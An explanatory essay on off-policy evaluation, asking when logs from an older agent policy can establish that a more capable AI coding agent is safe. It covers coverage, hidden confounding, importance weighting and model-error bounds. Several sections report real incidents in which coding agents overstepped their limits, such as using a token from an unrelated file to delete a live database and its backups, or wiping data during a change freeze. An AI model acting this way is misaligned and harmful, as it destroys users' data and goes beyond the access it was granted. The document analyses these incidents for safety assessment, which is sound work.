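# When old logs can and cannot show that a new policy is safe

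## Old logs, a new policy and the three conditions that connect them

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy, or rule for choosing actions, would perform, using records collected under a different policy. It is useful when a live trial would be slow, expensive or dangerous, so people use it in medicine, pricing, recommendation systems and now the safety assessment of AI agents. However, the records describe only what happened under the old policy, and the new one may lead the system into situations they don't cover.

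On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of roughly 3,700 metres. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software carried over from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. One routine aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because earlier Ariane rockets needed it to handle a late hold in the countdown. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5, but it still computed a value tied to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value overflowed. The unit then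 shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical code and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they could go.

Ariane 4's early trajectory kept the value within range. The engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven variables at risk, protected four, and left three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep them small. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test exposed the unit to it. Lions saw a "definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. The Ariane 4 record was accurate, but a hundred more flights would not have shown whether the code was safe on Ariane 5, because none of them would have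 reached the velocities at which it failed.

### Policies, logs and models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act, a policy is a rule that picks an action from what a system observes. The rule may involve chance. It may also be a sequence of decision rules that respond to the whole history of perceptions and earlier decisions, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes. Economists also call a tax schedule or an interest-rate rule a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that this kind of policy is part of the environment in which people make their own choices. Policy evaluation in reinforcement learning usually holds that environment fixed.

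The old policy produced the logs, which record situations, actions and outcomes from its time in use. The new policy is the one being evaluated. An analyst can fit two kinds of model to the logs. A dynamics model estimates which situation follows from a given situation and action, and a risk model estimates the probability of harm from that situation and action. The analyst can then use both models to simulate the new policy step by step and add up the predicted risk, or can skip the models and reweight the logged outcomes directly. Rawat treats these as two ways of computing the same quantity. Both depend on the same assumptions about where the data came from, so an elaborate simulation is no safer than a simple average if those assumptions fail.

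### A coding agent with a live database

Suppose a company lets a coding agent write directly to its live database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, such as by running code or calling outside services. The situation is everything the agent can see: the task, the files and credentials it can access, and the output of earlier commands. The action is the next command. Harm means unrecoverable data loss. The old policy is last year's model with last year's settings. If a person had to approve each command, that person's habits are also part of the policy, because only approved commands reached the database.

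Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete some cloud storage, which turned out to hold the live database. The backups were stored close by and were deleted too. The deletion took one call to the hosting provider, Railway, whose set-up required no confirmation. Railway, which keeps disaster backups as well as its customers' own, later restored the data.

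On the strict definition, this was a deletion and not a harm, though it was bad for the people who arrived to collect rental cars and found no booking. The distinction matters because whether a deletion becomes a loss depends largely on the state of the backups, and an agent's logs may contain nothing about them. Some other cases count as harms, some don't, and some are hard to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software firm Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent destroyed a finished season, months of work, which by that account could not then air.

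### Three claims that sound alike

The decision about the new agent depends on whether its policy will be safe. Neither the old policy's safety nor the risk model's accuracy on old data implies that the new policy will be safe.

Suppose the old policy's logs hold 99,900 ordinary writes and 100 bulk deletions, and that one of the writes and two of the deletions caused permanent data loss. That is three losses in 100,000 commands, a rate that many companies would accept. Now suppose the new agent, in the same situations, chooses a bulk deletion one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand. Although each kind of command is as dangerous as before, the expected losses rise to about 201 per 100,000 commands, 67 times the old rate.

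Good predictions on old data do not close the gap. A model that answers "no loss" to every command is right 99,997 times out of 100,000. A more serious model may distinguish writes from deletions and still owe nearly all its measured accuracy to the writes, which make up 99.9 per cent of the test. Its estimate for bulk deletions could be wrong by a factor of five and the overall score would barely move. (The inference fails in the other direction as well: an ugly record is weak evidence against a successor that avoids the commands responsible for it.)

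### What must hold for the logs to give the answer

The figure of 201 came from a reweighting. Each logged command receives a weight, namely its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a bulk deletion the weight is 0.1/0.001, or 100. For an ordinary write it is 0.9/0.999, about 0.9. Multiply each loss by its weight, add up and divide by the number of records, and the result is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 100)/100,000, or about 0.2 per cent. In general:

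risk of the new policy = average over the old policy's logs of [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × harm

Here s is the situation, a is the action, π(a | s) is the probability that a policy picks a in s, and harm is 1 if loss followed and 0 if it did not. For a task of many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The equality follows from a few lines of algebra and is exact for an unlimited supply of logs. A finite set gives only an estimate, and two losses are little evidence to base it on. The equality also assumes that the same users keep bringing the same mix of tasks, and it needs three further conditions.

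**Coverage.** The logs must include every action the new policy might take in the situations it will reach. A motorist who has driven only in summer, for example, can't work out from experience how the car brakes on ice. Similarly, the Ariane 4 flights did not cover Ariane 5's trajectory. Formally, π_old(a | s) must be above zero wherever π_new(a | s) is. Otherwise, computing the weight requires dividing by zero, and there is no logged outcome to multiply by it.

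**No hidden confounding.** No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the old policy's action and the outcome. For example, parents might let a child swim only when a lifeguard is on duty, but keep a diary that mentions the swimming and not the lifeguard. Swimming looks safe in the diary, but a new rule of swimming on every hot day would carry the unrecorded risk of swimming without a lifeguard. In the database example, the unrecorded factor might be an operator who refused all deletions on nights when the backup job had failed. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. P(loss | deletion) is the frequency of loss among the deletions that occurred, while P(loss | do(deletion)) is the probability of loss if something makes the agent delete, whatever the operator knew.

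**Policy invariance** requires the relation between situation, action and outcome to be the same under the new policy as under the old one. For example, a side street is a quick way round a traffic jam until a navigation app sends everyone down it. In economics, this kind of failure is the subject of the Lucas critique. With the database, engineers may stop reviewing changes once the agent has earned a good reputation, and the same command then ends in loss more often than it did in the logs. Rawat lists drift and feedback from deployment among the field's open problems, since a value that an analyst correctly identifies in historical data may differ after deployment.

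Rawat divides the conditions differently, into four assumptions. Positivity is the same as coverage, and sequential exchangeability is the absence of hidden confounding. One of the remaining two requires each action label to name one well-defined intervention, with no spill-over from one case to another. The other requires the observed outcome to be the one belonging to the action taken. Together, these two cover part of what policy invariance requires. If some volumes hold their own backups and others do not, "delete this volume" is not one well-defined intervention unless the logs record which volumes do.

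Collecting more logs can improve coverage only of actions the old agent sometimes takes. If it makes bulk deletions one time in a thousand, ten times as many logs will contain roughly ten times as many deletions. If it never makes them because it lacks permission, more logs won't help, and someone has to let the old system try a wider range of actions.

Hidden confounding is worse, because more data makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. Rawat simulates an engine that an operator may keep or replace, with an unrecorded grade that affects both the operator's choice and the engine's chance of deteriorating. The true chance of deterioration for a low-mileage engine, if the operator keeps it, is 0.50. Twenty simulated sets of logs, each with 2,000 histories of forty periods, give an average estimate of 0.599, and the exact calculation for unlimited data gives 0.600. More histories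 would not correct this error, but recording the grade and adjusting for it brings the estimate to 0.498. Bareinboim and colleagues argue more generally that data, memory and computation will not eventually settle every decision problem.

More logs from the old policy cannot establish policy invariance either, because they all come from before the change. They only show the old arrangement in more detail.

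### What "more capable" changes

The phrase "a more capable agent" can cover several changes at once, and they strain the conditions in different ways.

The agent may take new actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It found that the share spent operating software (deploying it, configuring it, running pipelines) rose from 14 to 21 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Operating software is the kind of work that brings an agent near a live database. A more capable agent can also get past an obstacle that had been acting as a safeguard without anyone listing it as one. At PocketOS, the decisive step was finding and using a token. A weaker agent might have stopped at the credential error, and its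 logs would have shown a harmless failed task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, told critics that the firm was already running the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in its configuration.

Longer action sequences raise the risk per task even if no single step grows riskier. At one loss per 100,000 commands, and assuming the commands are independent, a task of ten commands has a risk of about one in 10,000 and a task of a hundred about one in 1,000. Anthropic counted around ten actions per user prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Long runs also lead to situations that short ones never reach, so coverage can fail even when each command is familiar. An earlier Anthropic study found that turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The rise was smooth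 across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition played a part. If so, the policy in force can change without a change of model.

Wider permissions often arrive the same way, through a change of settings. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 per cent. The old policy consisted of the agent and the approver together. Without the approver, commands that would have been stopped at a prompt reach the database, so the policy is a different one. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newcomers, so they seem to have moved from checking commands beforehand to watching them run. That may work well enough for most commands, but some do irreversible damage before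 anyone can interrupt, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of actions in a sample of nearly a million to be irreversible, so an average over all actions gives almost no information about the ones for which interruption comes too late.

Finally, different users change the agent's tasks and the environment it works in. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and outside software the fastest-growing groups are in management, sales and law. These users may bring different tasks, databases and checking habits. If the logs record these differences, an analyst can reweight the situations as well as the actions, as long as the old logs include some users of each kind. But logs are unlikely to show whether a user tests backups, so the reweighted average still reflects the old users in that respect.

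## Checking that the logs cover what the new policy will do

Coverage is the condition an analyst can check most directly. The logs record what the old agent did, and the analyst can run the new agent on the same situations, with its commands blocked, to see how often it would act differently. Usually the logs contain only a few records of the old agent taking the action in question, and the analyst has to work out how much evidence they provide.

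### One decision per session

Suppose that in each session an agent makes one choice that matters: whether to write to the live database. In situation s, the new policy's risk is the sum, over the possible actions a, of π_new(a | s) × P(harm | s, a). The logs come from the old policy, so they give averages in the old policy's proportions. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(a | s) changes nothing:

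sum of π_new(a | s) × P(harm | s, a) = sum of π_old(a | s) × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × P(harm | s, a)

The right-hand side is the same reweighting as in the bulk-deletion example, with the bracket as the weight. Statisticians call it importance weighting.

Suppose the old agent wrote to the database in 1 per cent of 10,000 sessions, and the new one would write in 40 per cent. Suppose also that harm follows 2 per cent of sessions with a write and 0.1 per cent of those without one, and that no unrecorded factor made the old agent more likely to write when it was safe.

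| Session | Old logs | Share under new agent | Weight | Harms in logs | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 100 | 40% | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| No write | 9,900 | 60% | 0.61 | about 10 | 6 |

The logged harm rate is about 0.12 per cent. The weighted harms come to 86 in 10,000, so the new agent's rate is about 0.86 per cent, seven times as high.

That estimate is right on average, but two records account for 80 of the 86 weighted harms. Even if the true rate of harm from writes is 2 per cent, a hundred writes will include no harmful ones about 13 per cent of the time. The analyst would then report a harm rate of 0.06 per cent for the new agent, half the old agent's rate, when the new agent is seven times as dangerous as the old one.

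The effective sample size puts a number on this fragility. An average of m equally weighted records has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single record. A weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². Setting the two equal gives

m = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 163,600, so m is about 611. Equivalently, m is the number of records divided by 16.4, the average squared weight. Subtracting 1 from that average gives a chi-squared distance of 15.4 between the two policies. This distance is zero when the policies behave identically.

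Even 611 is too high here, because the formula treats every record as equally noisy, whereas the harms are concentrated in the records with the largest weights. The 10,000 logged sessions measure harm about as precisely as 266 sessions with the new agent would, based on the variance of the harm estimate itself.

### Several decisions per session

The probability of a whole session of decisions is the probability of the opening situation multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. When the analyst divides the new policy's product by the old policy's, the probabilities of the opening and of the environment's responses cancel because they are the same under both policies. Only the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities remain, multiplied together, so the analyst needs no model of the environment.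 This is the method's main attraction.

The products spread out very fast as the number of decisions grows. If a session contains three independent decisions like the one above, the average squared weight is 16.4 cubed, or about 4,380, so 10,000 logged sessions give about as much information as two sessions run with the new agent. This happens because the old agent rarely writes more than once in a session. The new agent would write at least twice in 35 per cent of its sessions, but the logs contain only about three such sessions. It would write all three times in 6.4 per cent of sessions, while the old agent does so in one session in a million.

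Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the general rule that if no single ratio exceeds C, the weight of a session of H steps can reach C to the power H, and the number of logged sessions needed for a given accuracy grows in the same way. They call this the curse of horizon. In their example, a system has one situation and two actions, and the old policy picks between them by tossing a coin. A modest log is enough to learn what each action does. But to evaluate a policy that always takes the first action over 20 steps, importance weighting can use only sessions in which the coin picked that action 20 times in a row, about one in a million.

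*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) measured the spread of weighted scores on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The test used 100,000 runs of 20 steps each, and no unweighted score could exceed 1. The largest weighted score observed was about 316, the largest possible was about 2.5 billion, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound that depends on the largest possible value, guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the new policy scores at least −5,831,000.

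### Actions that never occur in the logs

Suppose the old agent never wrote to the database because it lacked permission. All 10,000 sessions now have the same weight, 0.6, and the weighted estimate of the harm rate is 0.06 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 40.06 per cent, because the logs contain no data on the 40 per cent of sessions in which the new agent would write to the database.

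The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because it measures only how uneven the weights are among the records that exist. The weights here are equal, so it comes out at 10,000, its best possible value. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.6, because 40% of the new agent's behaviour has no counterpart in the logs. Analysts often rescale the weights to average 1, which reduces the noise, but doing so here would remove the only sign that the logs are missing this behaviour.

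When the logs lack actions that the new policy would take, the way the analyst scores outcomes determines whether the estimate errs on the safe side. Thomas and colleagues prove that when scores cannot be negative, missing actions can only lower the estimate. If a harmless session scores 1 and a harmful one 0, unlogged behaviour counts as harmful, so a lower bound on safety still holds. If harm scores 1 instead, unlogged behaviour counts as harmless, and the estimate can understate the harm.

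Putting a floor under the old policy's probabilities, a common way to prevent huge weights, has the same bias. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) studied advertising logs in which nobody had recorded those probabilities. Strehl and colleagues estimated them by regression and then applied a floor. They show that the floor makes rarely logged actions look less rewarding than they are, or less harmful when the outcome is harm. In the database example, a floor of 5 per cent cuts the weight of a write from 40 to 8 and the estimated risk from 0.86 to 0.22 per cent. Errors in the regression also distort the weights. An analyst who estimates the old write rate at 2 per cent when it was 1 per cent halves the weight of every write.

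Logs often contain some uses of an action and no harm. If each use independently causes harm with probability p, the chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred harmless writes therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a harm rate above about 3 per cent per write.

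Applying the rule to all 10,000 sessions gives a rate below 0.03 per cent, which is correct for the old agent. But the hundred writes only limit the risk per write to 3 per cent, so an agent that writes in 40 per cent of its sessions could have a risk of up to 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 per cent, per session. That is 40 times as high. Lowering the limit per write to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 harmless writes, and the old agent would need 300,000 sessions to produce them. If the logs contain no writes, the rule gives no limit on the risk per write.

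### Simulating the new policy with a learned model

Jiang and Xie's coin-tossing example suggests a way around the curse of horizon. Importance weighting treats each session as a whole, but a dynamics model can learn from individual steps and recombine them. The 10,000 sessions of three decisions contain 30,000 decisions, about 300 of them writes. If the recorded situation includes everything about the past that affects what happens next, an analyst can pool all 300, and the effective sample size is about 1,830 decisions instead of two sessions. That condition may not hold. For example, a second write may be dangerous only because the first left a table half converted, and the model will miss this if the logs don't record the state of the table.

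The model will also be slightly wrong at every step. Let ε be its one-step error, the largest difference, for any event, between the probability that the model assigns to it at the next step and the true probability. If the model and the real system start in the same situation, we can couple their random outcomes so that they diverge at any given step with probability at most ε. The probability that they diverge at some point within H steps is then at most H × ε. Until they diverge, they agree on whether harm has occurred, so the model's estimate of the risk is off by at most H × ε. This is the simplest form of the simulation lemma. With an error of 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 5 percentage points.

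Textbook versions of this bound look worse. The one in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) grows with the square of the horizon because it bounds a total reward that itself grows with the horizon, whereas a probability of harm cannot exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets errors add up to a probability greater than 1. They instead track the overlap between the model and reality, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its size at each step. For the example this gives 4.9 per cent instead of 5, so the refinement matters only when errors are large or sequences are long. Their result also requires the error to stay below ε in every situation, which no finite log can establish.

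*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) uses a more practical version based on the average error. This average is over the situations and actions that occur under the new policy, but the analyst has measured the error on those that occurred under the old one. To convert the measured error, the analyst must multiply it by the density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any combination of situation and action is more frequent under the new policy than under the old one.

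Suppose a model makes no errors except on one kind of command, where its error is 0.1. If that command makes up 1 per cent of the old steps, the average error on old data is 0.001. If it makes up 20 per cent of the new agent's steps, the density ratio is 20 and the average error rises to 0.02. Over 50 steps the bound is 50 × 0.02, or 100 per cent, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Even if the error were at most 0.02 in every situation, Lobel and Parr's form of the bound would lower it only to 64 per cent.

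The ratio depends on which situations the new policy will reach, and that depends on the true dynamics, which the model was meant to supply. Jiang and Xie note that the ratio generally cannot be known for this reason. An analyst can estimate it by running the new policy in the model, but the estimate will be least reliable where coverage is poor.

The model's error also has to be measured in the right way. Jiang observes that many models predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the real one. A prediction can be close by this measure and still be a state that the real system can never enter, in which case the simulation lemma gives no guarantee.

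Testing a model by replaying logged actions can also favor a false model over the true one, as a small counterexample by Jiang shows. A real system moves to state A or state C with equal probability, and an action that earns a reward of 1 in A earns 0 in C, and vice versa. The true model samples its state independently of the log, so its predicted reward differs from the logged one half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A false model always moves to an invented state B, where every action earns 1/2, so its squared error is only 1/4. The false model therefore scores better on the test, but it predicts that the best policy earns 1/2, when that policy actually earns 1.

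### Why an optimised policy finds the model's mistakes

The model's errors matter more if a developer uses it to choose the new policy than if the policy is chosen independently, because the search favours whatever the model overrates. Suppose ten actions each cause harm one time in five, and each appears in the logs once. Each action has an 80% chance that its single use went well, in which case a model fitted to that use puts the risk at zero. It is practically certain that at least one of the ten has a clean record, and a search for the safest-looking action will pick one that does. This requires no malice or cleverness, since choosing the best of many noisy estimates tends to select those with an error in their favour.

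Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, ran this experiment on a grid of 25 squares. An agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move went as intended only 75 per cent of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated a log with the old policy, fitted a model to it, computed the best policy for that model and scored that policy in the real grid. They repeated this process 100,000 times.

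On average the optimised policies beat the old one, but in the worst 1 per cent of runs they did very badly, at times even with very large logs. The old policy took some actions so rarely that a big log might still hold only one or two examples, and the optimised policies were, in the paper's words, "falsely taking advantage of those chimaeras". The researchers then changed only the coverage, keeping the same grid and learning method but collecting the logs with a policy that moved at random. Plain optimisation became safe with 100 logged runs.

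A second experiment used a simulated helicopter, a neural network and logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Across 300 runs, standard Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions without modelling the dynamics, did worse on average than the old policy. The worst tenth of its runs got the lowest possible score. So the problem is optimising against any estimate backed by little data, whether or not that estimate is a dynamics model.

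### Guarantees that hold, and what they cost

Thomas and colleagues' bound is the most direct tool for judging a finished policy. They cap every weighted score at a threshold. This cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. For the car in the valley, the bound is 0.154, compared with the −5,831,000 above.

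They also tried it on a simulator fitted to visitors' behaviour on a large company's website. The old policy for choosing advertisements earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With 2 million logged visitors, the 95 per cent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, barely above the old policy's score. With 5 million it was 0.0803. A busy website can log that many visitors in weeks, but few operators have millions of comparable agent sessions, and these two policies chose between only two classes of advertisement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, uses the bound to search for a new policy. The user sets a performance floor and an error probability, and the chance that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is no greater than that probability.

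Strict bounds need so much data that people look for bounds that need less. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes normal approximations as the usual practice. For the database example, a normal approximation gives 0.86 per cent plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, a range that includes negative probabilities of harm. Another option is bootstrapping, which redraws records from the logs many times to see how much the estimate varies. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), it can cut the data requirement by an order of magnitude, though its bounds are approximate. The approximation is unreliable for rare harms. If the hundred logged writes happened to cause no harm, no redrawn sample will contain a harmful write either, and the bootstrap will give a very narrow range around a figure that is much too low.

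*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives a confidence bound that widens as the new policy differs more from the old one. The width depends on the average squared weight, which was 16.4 in the database example. When both policies draw actions from bell curves, this average becomes infinite once the new curve is sufficiently wider than the old one. The estimate then has no finite variance, even though each policy can produce every action of the other and so coverage holds in the basic sense of "above zero".

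Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the logs for each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the old one did. It can optimise freely among the other actions. In the helicopter task, the new policy outperformed the old one on average with a threshold as low as 1, and in the worst tenth of runs with a threshold of 8 or more.

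The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The paper gives a formula for how many records of each action in each situation are enough for a chosen accuracy. For the 25-square grid, with a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 8 million, while the experiments used thresholds of around 20. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds is therefore experimental. The rule would also prevent a new agent from writing to the database more often than the old one until the logs held enough writes, even if it had good reasons to do so. A variant lets the new policy take rarely logged actions less often than the old one, but not more often. It did better in most of the tests, but the authors have no safety guarantee for it.

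Pessimism replaces the hard rule with a penalty for uncertainty. The developer computes a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate policy and chooses the policy with the highest bound. A policy that relies on rarely logged actions has a wide interval and therefore a low bound, so it is usually not chosen. Jiang and Xie show that the chosen policy falls short of any other candidate by no more than the uncertainty about that candidate. If the logs cover a good policy well, the chosen policy will therefore be nearly as good, even if the logs cover other policies poorly.

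The amount of pessimism has to be set carefully. In the grid experiments, one pessimistic method learned to stay in the middle, where the data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty for rare actions. It worked very well on average with the penalty set to 0.003, stayed in the middle at 0.004 or more, and behaved like plain optimisation at 0.002 or less. Someone with only the logs has no obvious way to find the setting that works.

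Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address a slightly different case, in which the policy can practise in the environment but learns from a flawed score. A risk model fitted to old logs is a score of this sort. Let r be the correlation between the flawed score and the true one over the old policy's behaviour, and measure all gains in standard deviations under the old policy. Then

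true gain ≥ (1/r) × [apparent gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared distance between the two policies' visits to situations and actions. With the distance of 15.4 from the database example and a correlation of 0.9, a new policy must look better by more than 1.7 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. With a correlation of 0.99, it must look better by 0.55. If the new policy does anything that the old one never did, the distance is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

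The distance between the old and new policies has to include the situations they reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving slightly less insulin at each step, a small change in behaviour, led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The old policy's true score was −72.6 (in thousands, higher being better). Optimising the flawed score without a penalty lowered the true score to −599.0. A penalty on changes in the choice of action, using the measure common in language-model training, gave −73.4, no better than the old policy. A chi-squared penalty on changes in the situations and actions visited gave −47.6. For a policy that acts many times in a row, closeness to the old policy at each step is therefore poor evidence of safety.

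### Recent work on coverage

Older theory required logs that cover every policy under consideration. But if each path through a branching tree is a separate policy, 20 choices between two actions make about a million policies, and no log covers them all well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how researchers weakened this requirement to coverage of a single target policy. The weaker requirement helps a developer, who can pick a policy that the logs happen to support. It changes little for an assessor who receives a finished agent, because the assessor has always needed coverage of only that agent.

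Work on faster learning also requires coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies policies that are penalized for straying from a reference policy, and it assumes that the logs cover what the best such policy will do. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that without further assumptions, reliable improvement is impossible when the density ratio is infinite. When coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range instead of a single figure and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

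Some of those further assumptions are reasonable. Jiang and Xie show that if risk depends additively on a few features, the logs need to cover the features but not every combination of them. An agent might never have deleted a large database, but if it has deleted small ones and edited large ones, an additive model can estimate the risk of deleting a large one. That estimate will be wrong if size and deletion are dangerous only together, and logs that lack the combination can't show whether they are.

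*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) weakens the condition in another way. It averages over all the models that remain plausible given the data, whereas earlier work guarded against the worst of them. Its measure of coverage never exceeds the worst-case measure, but it depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about which models are plausible. For rare and severe harms, the worst plausible model may matter more than the average.

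Logs often record only how a session ended, for example that data were lost, and not which command caused the loss. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) discusses methods that divide a session's outcome among its steps, so that the amount of data needed depends on how well the logs cover single steps instead of whole sessions. This works when the outcome is a sum of contributions from the steps. For other kinds of outcome, according to the paper, learning from whole-session results may be statistically intractable. Harm caused by a particular combination of commands may well be of this kind.

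The remaining option is to collect better logs. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of recommendation systems often mix in a small share of random choices so that the data can be used for later evaluations. In the database example, raising the old agent's write rate from 1 to 5 per cent would lift the effective sample size from 611 to about 2,800. With three decisions per session, the same change would raise it from about two to about 218. At the assumed rates, the extra writes would cause about eight more harms in the first case and 23 in the second. Running the agent on a copy of the database would avoid those harms, as long as commands have the same effects on the copy as on the live system.

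## Checking for hidden causes of the old policy's choices

An analyst can usually find gaps in coverage by counting how often each action occurs in the logs, but can't detect a hidden confounder this way, however many examples of an action the logs contain.

### Seeing a write and causing one

Suppose half of a company's databases have a working backup, but the logs don't say which. The human operators knew. They allowed a risky write in 18 per cent of sessions on databases with a backup and in 2 per cent of sessions on databases without one. A write causes permanent loss 1 per cent of the time if there is a backup and 21 per cent of the time if there isn't. In 10,000 sessions, that gives:

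| Database | Sessions | Writes | Harms | Harm per write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 5,000 | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| No backup | 5,000 | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| All (what the logs show) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

A new agent then takes over and ignores backups, so half its writes go to unprotected databases, and harm follows 11 per cent of them. An analyst using the logs would have predicted 3 per cent.

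Both figures average the same two risks, 1 and 21 per cent. They differ in how much weight each risk gets. With b standing for the state of the backup:

P(harm | write) = sum over b of P(b | write) × P(harm | write, b) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

P(harm | do(write)) = sum over b of P(b) × P(harm | write, b) = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%

The do-operator in the second line stands for an intervention. It replaces the mechanism that previously chose the action and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. In the logs, a write is a sign that the database has a backup, because the operators rarely allowed writes without one. Once the agent writes whether or not there is a backup, a write no longer indicates that one exists.

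More sessions would not correct the 3 per cent. Neither would a more sophisticated risk model, and it would still pass every test on held-out logs. The trouble is that quite different processes produce identical records:

| How the operators behaved | Logged write rate | Logged harm per write | True harm per write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed 10% of writes everywhere | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Allowed 5.3% where a write would cause loss, 10.3% elsewhere | 10% | 3% | 5.7% |
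| Allowed 18% with a backup, 2% without | 10% | 3% | 11% |

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable". Hidden confounding can bias an estimate in either direction. If doctors give a drug to the sickest patients, it looks less effective than it is. If they give it only to the patients it suits best, it looks as though it would work for everyone.

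### The confounded Markov decision process

For tasks with many steps, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. A confounded Markov decision process has recorded states s, actions x and rewards y, together with unrecorded noise u that the environment draws afresh at each step. Three functions drive it:

- the old policy's action is x = f_X(s, u)
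- the reward is y = f_Y(s, x, u)
- the next state is f_S(s, x, u)

The old policy is confounded when the part of u that affects the action also affects the reward or the next state. The intervention do(π) replaces f_X with a new policy that chooses actions using only s, and leaves the other two functions unchanged. A dynamics model fitted to the logs averages over the values of u that usually accompanied each action, but under the new policy, u will occur in its ordinary proportions whichever action is chosen. The dynamics model and the risk model can therefore both be wrong, even with perfect coverage.

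Li and colleagues demonstrate this with the video game Pong. They recorded an expert agent that could see the whole screen, then gave a learner the recordings with the opponent masked out. The expert hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and could not return it. With the opponent hidden, centre shots look better than they are. Standard deep Q-learning did not find an effective policy from these recordings. It also failed when it played the masked game itself, so part of the difficulty is not seeing the opponent. But it did worse when it learned from the expert's recordings.

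### Recording what the old policy saw

The most direct remedy is to log everything that influenced the old policy's choices. If the logs include the state of the backup, the analyst can estimate the two risks separately, weight each by one half and get 11 per cent. Only 100 of the 1,000 writes were to unprotected databases, so the estimate is noisier than one would expect from the total.

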